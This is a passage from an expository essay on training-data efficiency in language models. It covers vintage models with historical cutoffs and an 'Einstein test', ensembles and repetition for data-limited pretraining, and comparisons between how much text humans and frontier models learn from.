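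Most of GPT-1900's answers failed, and Hla thought it was probably producing plausible words without understanding the physics. The occasional success is also hard to judge in hindsight, because someone who knows about photons can pick out the one answer in many that describes something like them. GPT-1900 gave no sign that it could do the same, and the Einstein test would have required it to commit to an answer.

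Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating elevator. This nearly states the equivalence principle, so even a perfect answer would have relied heavily on the prompt. The photoelectric prompt has a milder form of the same problem. The model's training text ended before 1900, so the prompt had to include the puzzling measurements of electron energy that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, and the choice of measurements is itself a hint.

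A later cutoff reduces the need for such help. *GPT-1905*, which Hla published under the username mhla, describes a follow-up model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. The training text includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon.

### talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford introduced a larger vintage model in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

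They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web text. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language understanding and working with numbers.

One experiment tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. Vintage models of several sizes were given a few working Python functions as examples, then 100 attempts at each new problem. They solved far fewer problems than modern models with the same design, though the share rose slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the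 alphabet, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, though it is far from evidence that the model can invent something new.

Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, made a similar measurement on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, using several vintage models, including their own 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM. Events after the vintage models' cutoffs were more surprising to them, while surprise stayed comparatively flat across the centuries for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. The rise therefore isn't just because recent events are harder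 to predict from a short description.

Talkie's surprise is milder for the 1930s and 1940s than for later decades, which could reflect either foresight or leaked text. A model trained on text about the 1920s should predict 1935 better than 1965, but some text from the 1930s and 1940s did get into talkie's training data, and that could produce the same pattern.

### Leaks, bad scans and modern teachers

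Later text gets into an old corpus through misdated documents and through modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronistic phrases, but talkie still contained information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. According to 张, the team found that its 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

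Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits from their corpus. They mention another vintage model that still outputs "Digitized by Google". A leaked encyclopedia article on Einstein could ruin a physics test, though a library stamp would not. Models usually learn a rare fact only after it appears many times in their training data, so talkie's knowledge of the United Nations suggests that quite a lot of later text got into its corpus.

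Scanning errors, by contrast, make a model look less capable than its sources would allow. Every text from 1930 has to go through software that converts page images into characters. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the output of conventional software achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text, which is worse for this purpose. Errors probably affect equations more than ordinary prose, and a physics test depends on equations.

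Post-training poses another problem, because the usual materials for teaching a model to answer questions are modern. Levine and colleagues started with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers and trained talkie to score higher. Its average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a scale of one to five. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

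After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists, like a modern website. A change of style matters little, but a judge that knows modern physics could also pass on some of that knowledge by giving higher grades to answers that lean towards it. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer as a training example only if every word in it, apart from common function words such as "the", came from the historical passage it was based on. This largely keeps later knowledge out of the answers, though a modern model still wrote the first 1,000 questions and judged the quality of the examples.

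Yakura and colleagues add that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its training cutoff. Even talkie's modern counterpart was trained on cleaner text about different subjects, so the difference in their performance can't be attributed to the cutoff alone.

### How little a small model's failure shows

GPT-1900 trained on about a thousandth as many tokens as today's leading models, and talkie on about a hundredth. Training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took in 2020.

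The relevant text is even scarcer than these comparisons suggest. A collection of Royal Society papers makes up only 70 million of the 54 billion tokens in Luo and colleagues' corpus, or 0.13%, though the scanned library books also include works of science. The corpora for GPT-1900, TypewriterLM and talkie are also almost entirely in English. Much of the important physics of the time was in German, and the standard account of the mathematics Einstein needed for general relativity, by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, was in French.

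Luo and colleagues tested vintage and modern models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
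| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions must be unfair to a model trained on text up to 1900. But a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions would fail to discover quantum mechanics whether or not the text of its time contained enough clues, so its failure is almost no evidence about what a better learner could do with the same text. talkie's lead over GPT-2 XL, which was trained on modern web pages, suggests that old text is not the only reason the smaller vintage models do poorly.

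Larger models are possible. In April, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026. They also estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Even a trillion tokens is small by current standards, so to match today's frontier models, a vintage model would have to learn much more from each token.

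More recent cutoffs avoid much of the trouble with scanning and scarce text. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models trained on scientific papers, patents and web text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. These models fill in missing words rather than write answers, so researchers could not give them the Einstein test. But researchers could test text-writing models with the same cutoffs on hundreds of modest discoveries from the following years. They could then measure how the success rate changed with scale, which they can't do with a single question about relativity.

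### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Some researchers expect language models to fail the Einstein test at any scale. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that these models are "structurally incapable" of inventing the premises of a theory like general relativity.

The argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, metal expands when heated and rails are metal, so rails expand in summer. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as rails, wires and pans that all grew longer in the heat. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation. Suggesting that a rail buckled because the day was hot is an abduction, and so is proposing a new law.

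Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, equals its inertial mass, which determines how hard it is to accelerate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied general relativity's premises either, because it only derives what existing premises imply.

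That leaves abduction. In Zahavy's account, Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating elevator would feel, and recognising that it would feel the same as gravity. A language model has only words for these experiences. Zahavy proposes a world model, a system that simulates an environment in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the elevator's cable and observing what happens.

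Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. Zahavy also grants that it could identify the conflict between the constant speed of light in James Clerk Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time, and find the mistake about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years. Since the equivalence principle was in print by 1907, these concessions imply that a language model might pass Hassabis's 1911 version of the test.

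### The case against

The claim about prediction error is partly right. Suppose a rival theory with an adjustable constant allowed Mercury's extra drift to be anywhere up to 100 arcseconds per century in either direction, while general relativity predicts the observed value to within about 2. The match then favors general relativity by a factor of about 50, or 6 bits. As with the falling apple, this is far too little to single out a theory that may take thousands of bits to state.

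However, a learner can have good reasons to look for a new theory without a large prediction error, and several were in print before general relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Anyone who accepts special relativity therefore needs a new theory of gravity, however well Newton's fits the planets. Inertial and gravitational mass had also been found equal to one part in a billion. Newton's theory would work just as well mathematically if they differed, so their agreement suggests that they are the same thing. And by 1909, photographs of solar eclipses had practically ruled out Vulcan.

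A learner with a reason to look for a new theory can propose many and test them, as physicists did. Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity, but it made Mercury's orbit drift in the wrong direction. Einstein's own draft theory of 1913 accounted for only 18 of the missing 43 arcseconds, and Zahavy lists this failure among the problems that led Einstein to abandon it. The measurement of Mercury's orbit could not have suggested general relativity, but it was very useful for rejecting rival theories. Nobody knows how many candidates a model would have to try before it reached the right one, but not knowing how long the search would take doesn't show that a language model is incapable of it.

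There is little evidence that physical sensation is necessary. It consists mainly of Einstein's own descriptions of how he thought, and Zahavy reports no experiment in which a simulator helped a model find a new principle. Text also contains many descriptions of falling, and people who have never been in an accelerating elevator can follow Einstein's argument from a written account. Even if Einstein needed the imagined sensation to find the principle, another learner might reach it from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

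Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that something is missing but give a different reason. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, they found AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They argue that a large enough search easily produces new ideas, but that judging which ones are worth years of work is much harder. They don't attribute the gap to a lack of creativity, since AI had by then disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics.

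Shalyt and colleagues think good physicists have a feeling for this that they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein held on to an unpopular idea for a decade. If this view is right, part of what a discoverer needs is scarce in the training data. An ideal reasoner might still infer it from the record of which ideas succeeded and failed, but that record is incomplete, because scientists seldom publish the ideas they abandon.

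The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiments, takes a middle position. According to 张, Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But the AI was combining ideas from the existing mathematical literature, and Mullainathan does not think that current models can infer a general theory from sparse data. That judgement relies on the orbit experiments, which used small networks.

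Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds, where researchers invent hidden laws and see whether the systems can find them. No later text can leak from an invented world, no pages need scanning, and researchers can generate as much data as they like. A failure there would therefore be much more informative than GPT-1900's. If AI systems could find simple theories in such worlds and rediscover historical ones, but still found no comparable new theories about the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complex, or too hard to test, for anyone to find.

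## How much more can be learned from the same text by spending more compute?

The vintage models had little text to learn from. One remedy is to spend more computation on each page, and since 2025 several groups have measured how much text this can replace. In most of their experiments, a model trained with extra computation matched one trained in a standard way on two to thirteen times as much text. However, the datasets were tiny, and the results depend heavily on what each group counted as standard training.

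### What an infinitely large model would save

The Chinchilla formula, for N parameters and D tokens, provides a first estimate:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the second term by α%, and the missing tokens raise the third by β%. At the best split, these two changes cancel:

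α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The loss above 1.69 is then (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no second term, so it reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens D′, where

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5

For example, under the formula, a compute-optimal model trained on a trillion tokens has about 0.18 nats of avoidable loss from limited data and 0.15 from limited size. An infinitely large model would reach the same loss with 117 billion tokens, about 8.5 times less text. Much of this saving comes from the first increases in size. A model ten times the compute-optimal size needs 3.7 times less text, and one a hundred times that size needs 6 times less.

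In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind the formula and fitted it again. Their exponents were about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, which lowers the maximum saving from a factor of 8.5 to about 7.

Both numbers describe models of a conventional design that see each token once, not learning in general. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that the main use of a scaling law is to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Wilson (2026) found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that making a network deeper during training changes the scaling exponents. A 7.4-billion-parameter model of this kind matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a collection of language tests using about a twentieth of the compute.

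The constants also depend on the text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better datasets reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The recipe that the formula describes also cannot reach the formula's limit, because a very large model trained on little text starts to get worse. When Kim and colleagues trained models in the usual way on 200 million tokens, one with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the formula's separate terms for size and data. These terms imply that a shortage of text raises the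 loss of large and small models equally, but in the paper's experiments it raised the loss of large models more.

### Repeating the text

The simplest way to spend more compute on a fixed text is to train on it again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit of further passes soon fades. They summarised this in a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth:

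D_effective = U · [1 + R · (1 − e^(−r/R))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and R is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and additional passes can't raise that multiple above about 16.

With extra passes over the same text, a model eventually overfits, meaning its loss on new text rises. This formula doesn't account for overfitting, so it treats extra passes as never harmful. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's group knew this and left most of the affected runs out of their fit.

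Suppose a small corpus contains the phrase "the mayor of" twice, both times followed by "Odense". After thirty passes over the corpus, a model may be almost certain that "Odense" comes next. That lowers its loss on the training text, but greatly raises its loss on new text wherever another town follows the phrase. Two examples don't justify such certainty, and an ideal reasoner would not become more confident by rereading them.

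### Regularization and ensembles

Techniques that discourage overfitting are called regularization. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. Kim and colleagues' estimate of a fivefold gain starts with tuning weight decay. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 2,000 books, and found that their largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, roughly thirty times the usual 0.1.

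With the right setting for each size, larger models were always better. The loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, it would remove only about a fifth of the corresponding term.

An ensemble did better still. It combines the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each starting from different random parameters. If one model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/32, their surprises are 1 bit and 5 bits, or 3 bits on average. Averaging the probabilities first gives 17/64, a surprise of only 1.9 bits. Kim and colleagues averaged the raw scores behind the probabilities, but the effect is similar. Three models of 300 million parameters together beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

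Each member of the best ensembles trained for twice as many passes as the best single model, with half the weight decay, so it overfitted more. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang and Miao, 2026) suggests that this works because part of the growing error late in training is random variation between models. Averaging cancels much of that variation, so each member can usefully train for longer. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that text often contains several clues to the next token, and that each model tends to learn one of them, with different members learning different clues.

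To find the limit, the researchers estimated the loss of an ensemble of infinitely many models at each model size, then estimated how that loss would change as the models became infinitely large. They converted the result into a data gain, which is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data gain |
|---|---|---|
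| Standard, with the best model size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 (estimated) | 2.29 |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 3.17 (estimated) | 5.17 |

Nobody can train the models in the last two rows, but most of the gain doesn't depend on extrapolation. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a data gain of 3.75. The baseline is also fair because it already includes repeated passes, so the 5.17 can't be compared directly with the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, whose baseline is trained on each token only once.

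### Putting the gain into a smaller model

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process the text. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. The loss was 3.32 for the ensemble, 3.57 for the best single model of that size, and 3.36 for the new model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. The ensemble was trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so this distillation added no outside information.

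A student trained on text from a single 300-million-parameter teacher also outperformed that teacher, even though the two were the same size. The student's loss roughly matched 3.43, the estimated limit for one infinitely large model. This need not violate the data processing inequality, because the teacher's text only has to make existing information easier to learn. One theory is that the student combines what it learns from the teacher with what its own random starting point leads it to learn, much like an ensemble of two models. The student's training data had to include the original text, since models trained only on the output of earlier models can deteriorate.

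The improvements carried over to three easy tests of everyday physical knowledge and school science, where the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. The researchers chose their recipes before running these tests, so the recipes weren't tuned to them. But the tests don't measure whether the ensemble can combine facts from separate documents, which the models in earlier experiments often failed to do. Some of the lower loss may come from cancelling accidental errors, as happened with the chess models that beat their teachers.

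Kim and colleagues report a larger gain, 17.5-fold, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. However, the 73-billion-token run used another group's settings. Better settings might have improved its score too, since smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the average on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Llama had also already been trained on far more text, so the experiment tests adding specialist knowledge rather than learning from a small corpus alone.

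### NanoGPT Slowrun

The research group Q Labs set a challenge to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens of web text with practically unlimited compute. Its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that by March 2026, an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text. The models in the ensemble used looping, which runs some of a network's layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

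In June 2026, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the gain to 12.9. Their inspiration was Solomonoff induction, but they averaged over a population of networks instead of all programs:

1. During a training run, the size of the parameter adjustments repeatedly rises and falls. The method saves a copy of the model at each low point. The next rise pushes the model towards a different solution, so a single run yields dozens of different models.
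2. After a few copies, each new one also learns to match the probabilities of the copy before it. If the text reads "the harbour was full of ships", the earlier copy may also give "boats" a fair probability, which conveys that the two words are alike.
3. Each model's weight in the average depends on how much it helps the group to predict text that none of them trained on.

The third step uses a little text beyond the 100 million training tokens. With 256 passes in total, the method reached a loss of 3.003 and a gain of about 12. Using 960 passes lowered the loss only to 2.987, which gives the gain of 12.9.

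Mandal and colleagues measure this method's gain against a weak baseline, a standard model whose loss is 4.73 with 100 million tokens and 3.05 with a billion, so we can't conclude that the method extracts two and a half times as much as Kim and colleagues' best recipe. Xu and colleagues got a loss of 3.88 on a different sample of 100 million tokens of web text, using a 257-million-parameter model with ordinary weight decay, just by choosing a good number of passes. Losses on different texts are only roughly comparable, but ordinary repetition might already count as a two- or threefold gain by the Slowrun measure.

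The q0 results also include a 16-fold data gain, calculated from average accuracy on the three tests that Kim and colleagues used. This figure is noisy because average accuracy rose only from 64.4% for the earlier ensemble to 66.0%, and each test score has a standard error of about one percentage point. On one test, the 960-pass version scored slightly lower than the 256-pass version, which reduced the calculated data gain from 17.0 to 14.7.

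Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, used a similar recipe on scientific data and found even larger gains in data efficiency over an established recipe in each field, up to 56-fold on molecules and up to 24-fold on DNA and on crystals. In one experiment on molecules, the loss fell by less than 3%, from 0.6095 for well-tuned repetition to 0.5935 for the ensemble. When extra data barely lowers the loss, even a small improvement is equivalent to a lot of data, so a 56-fold gain doesn't mean that the models know 56 times as much chemistry. The results are good evidence that the methods work on more than English text.

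### Diffusion models and hidden words

A diffusion language model learns to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting it from left to right. Each time it trains on a passage, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the rest. There are about a million ways to hide some of the tokens in a 20-token sentence, so the model rarely has to fill the same gaps twice. It also learns to use later words to predict earlier ones, which left-to-right models aren't trained to do.

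In 2025, two groups reported that diffusion models learn more than ordinary models from repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens, then repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

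The figures for the diffusion model are upper limits on its true loss, so the second row does not show that it is worse. Diffusion and ordinary models were also about equal at two other sizes. Most of the reported advantage of diffusion models therefore came from comparing them with ordinary models that were overfitting.

Hiding words still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models on each passage twice, once complete and once with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that, when added to strong weight decay, the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The larger model improved on six of eight test measures, including a rise of 10.2 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

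### Practising on artificial data

Another use of spare compute is to train a model on artificial data before it sees any human text. A short program can produce any number of strings of nested brackets, such as ([()][]), in which every opening bracket is closed later. These strings contain no facts about the world, but to predict them a model must keep track of which brackets are still open, as it must with nested clauses in a sentence.

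Earlier researchers had reported that practice on artificial data helps. In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, using brackets, patterns from cellular automata, and an artificial language for looking up names. When total compute was fixed, spending part of it on artificial data never lowered the loss on human text. Even with only 100 million tokens of human text, repeating that text worked better than adding artificial data.

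When training on brackets or automata was added to a full run on human text, using extra compute, it lowered the loss with 50 million or 100 million tokens of that text, but not with a billion. A likely reason is that a model with enough human text learns the same patterns from it.

Part of the earlier success came from a poor baseline. The researchers reproduced one experiment in which practice on automata improved perplexity, a measure derived from loss, by 5.4%. They then rescaled some of the random numbers the network starts with. The model that had not practiced on automata improved by 9%, and the two models became indistinguishable.

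The models also began to forget the artificial patterns as soon as training on human text started. Mixing the patterns into the whole run prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' performance on human text. Stern and colleagues conclude that a separate first stage is a poor use of artificial data, and leave open whether a better mixture would work. They did not test artificial data made by rewriting human documents, which would carry facts as well as patterns.

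### From millions of tokens to trillions

A present frontier model trains on roughly 100,000 times as much text as the models in these experiments. Kim and colleagues tested how their gain changes with the amount of text, but only up to 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a curve of the form

L = A/D^α + E

to each recipe. The values of α were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and those of E between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes have exactly the same α and E, the better one has the same data gain at every scale, equal to (A₂/A₁)^(1/α), where A₁ belongs to the better recipe and A₂ to the other. This is a reason to expect that the gain will persist, but a weak one. Each curve has three adjustable constants and only four points, and most of the points are themselves extrapolations.

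Related work has similar limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) covers many combinations of model size and repetition, but in one major set of experiments its repeated-data runs stop at 125 million parameters and 800 million distinct tokens. The best methods also seem to change with scale. When Satheesh and colleagues removed parts of their recipe for molecules one at a time, learning from the previous copy mattered most with the least data, while looping became more valuable as the dataset grew.

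Compute is a more immediate obstacle. The best Slowrun result used 18 parameters per token in each model and 960 passes in total. Keeping those ratios with 30 trillion tokens would take about 10^32 operations, roughly 350,000 times as many as a single compute-optimal run on the same text. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers could have enough for this in about nine years.

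Partial versions would come sooner. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, added terms for overfitting and ensembling to the Chinchilla formula and used it to plan a run on 5 trillion tokens. With 10^29 operations, the best choice would be an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule recommends, trained for several passes over the text. That budget is still about 13,000 times the compute of the ordinary run. Their recommended settings remained close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit the formula, but that test was far smaller than the planned run.

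Even if the gains hold at full scale, they would only delay the shortage of text. Training sets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, so a fivefold data gain would cover about twenty months of growth, and a thirteenfold gain about two and a half years.

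## How far are models from human data efficiency, and why?

A thirteenfold saving in text is small compared with the gap between a frontier model and a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words by age eighteen. Patel puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, though the top of that range is a guess. The gap is a factor of 100,000 with 20 trillion tokens and a million with 200 trillion.

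### What the ratio measures

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank found a smaller gap, a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Frank estimated that children hear at most about a million words a month, and that keen readers add about ten million a year. Children in homes with little talk may hear only 100,000 a month. Frank compared these counts with GPT-3's 500 billion tokens and Chinchilla's trillion. The table compares them with a trillion tokens and with the 30 trillion of a more recent model, counting each word as one token.

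| Person | Words so far | Gap to 1 trillion tokens | Gap to 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 170,000 | 5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 17,000 | 500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 33,000 | 1 million |
| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 2,500 | 75,000 |

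Patel's figure of 200 million words falls within Frank's range, so the two largely agree on how much language people learn from. The gap between models and people grew because developers collected more text, surely not because models became thirty times worse at learning.

This makes the ratio a poor measure of efficiency. It divides the text that developers chose to use by the text that a person encounters, and the two learners end up knowing different things. A frontier model has read medicine, case law and computer code in many languages, which no person has. The same problem affects the figure in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) that a human learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That is the time it takes to hear about a trillion words at 2,000 words an hour. It doesn't measure how many of those words a model needs to learn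 a language.

A better comparison would measure how much text each learner needs to reach the same level at one skill, and the answer depends heavily on the skill. The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. GPT-2 learned mostly from a collection of web pages. Patel and Han estimate that the public copy of that collection contains about 9 billion tokens, or about 35 times what a person encounters by adulthood. The gap on next-token prediction is therefore at most a factor of 35, and people may never match GPT-2. At the other extreme, Frank notes that a child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023, models trained on human amounts of language could not do anything similar.

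The interesting gap is therefore in general ability. It is large but hard to express as one number. Most proposed explanations involve some advantage that children have and that a word count leaves out.

### What 750 megabytes can hold

Perhaps evolution did most of the learning before birth. Some psychologists believe that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. If so, a newborn is more like a pretrained model than an untrained one, and childhood is more like fine-tuning.

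The genome limits how far this can go. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so recording it takes 2 bits per pair, or 6 billion bits (750 megabytes) in total. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte per base pair, but the smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the frontier, takes up terabytes. The genome is also too small to list the strengths of a brain's connections. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, so the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

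Patel concludes that evolution probably found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that each person still does the equivalent of training within a lifetime. This seems right, but evolution's contribution could still be very large. A program that trains a language model is far smaller than the human genome's 750 megabytes, and so is the difference between a good program and a bad one. Some prey animals, as Gwern mentions, can walk and even run within hours of birth, so a genome can evidently also build working control of four legs. Humans seem to inherit few finished skills of this kind, and a baby cannot crawl until it is more than 5,000 hours old.

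Evolution may also have shaped what children find rewarding. Curiosity helps a learner find informative experiences, and game-playing programs rewarded for novelty have succeeded at exploration games where earlier programs failed. A few such drives could be specified in very little code.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong makes the fullest case that the gap is partly an artefact, and its author stresses how much a learner's starting assumptions matter. The post describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple platform game. Players normally assume that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. Hiding the main visual cues raised the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Hiding what objects were and what they were for hardly affected a learning program, because it had no such assumptions.

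However, people aren't born knowing what a key is for, so a large part of this advantage comes from what they learn in childhood rather than from the genome. This earlier learning helps explain why a teenager learns to drive faster than an untrained network does, but it doesn't explain how the teenager learned everything else from so few words.

### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things, and by some counts this extra data closes the gap completely. The LessWrong post starts from a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and at 10 bytes per second each, they would carry about 1.15 petabytes in a child's first four years. That is 57 times the size of a 10-trillion-token training set, which takes up 20 terabytes.

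According to the post, LeCun's rate is too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second per fibre, not 80, and the two eyes see nearly the same scene. With these corrections, a child has received 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 300 terabytes, by age twelve. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much information as a frontier model.

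Patel counts the same experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is less than 1% of a large training set. Image models can represent a picture in a few hundred tokens, so one new picture a second for eighteen years comes to about 100 billion tokens. The optic-nerve count is thousands of times higher because it measures the data the nerve carries, which is equivalent to 3 million text tokens every second.

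Patel's count is probably closer to correct. As Gwern objects, someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives an enormous number of signals, but nearly all are predictable. Much of the rest may be noise, like the pixel detail in Finzi and colleagues' images.

Blind people provide a more direct test of whether the volume of visual data makes up for humans' shortage of words. If it did, blind children should need vastly more words than sighted children, and they don't. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, estimates in a comment on the LessWrong post that vision makes up over 99% of sensory data. Yet people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as others except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and still reach full general ability.

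These cases show only that a child can do without most sensory data. A blind child still handles objects, moves among them and hears them fall. Even a little of this experience may teach a child what words refer to, which a model trained on text has to work out from how people use them. Deaf children without accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulties, so a few million words at the right time seem to matter a great deal.

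### The size of the brain

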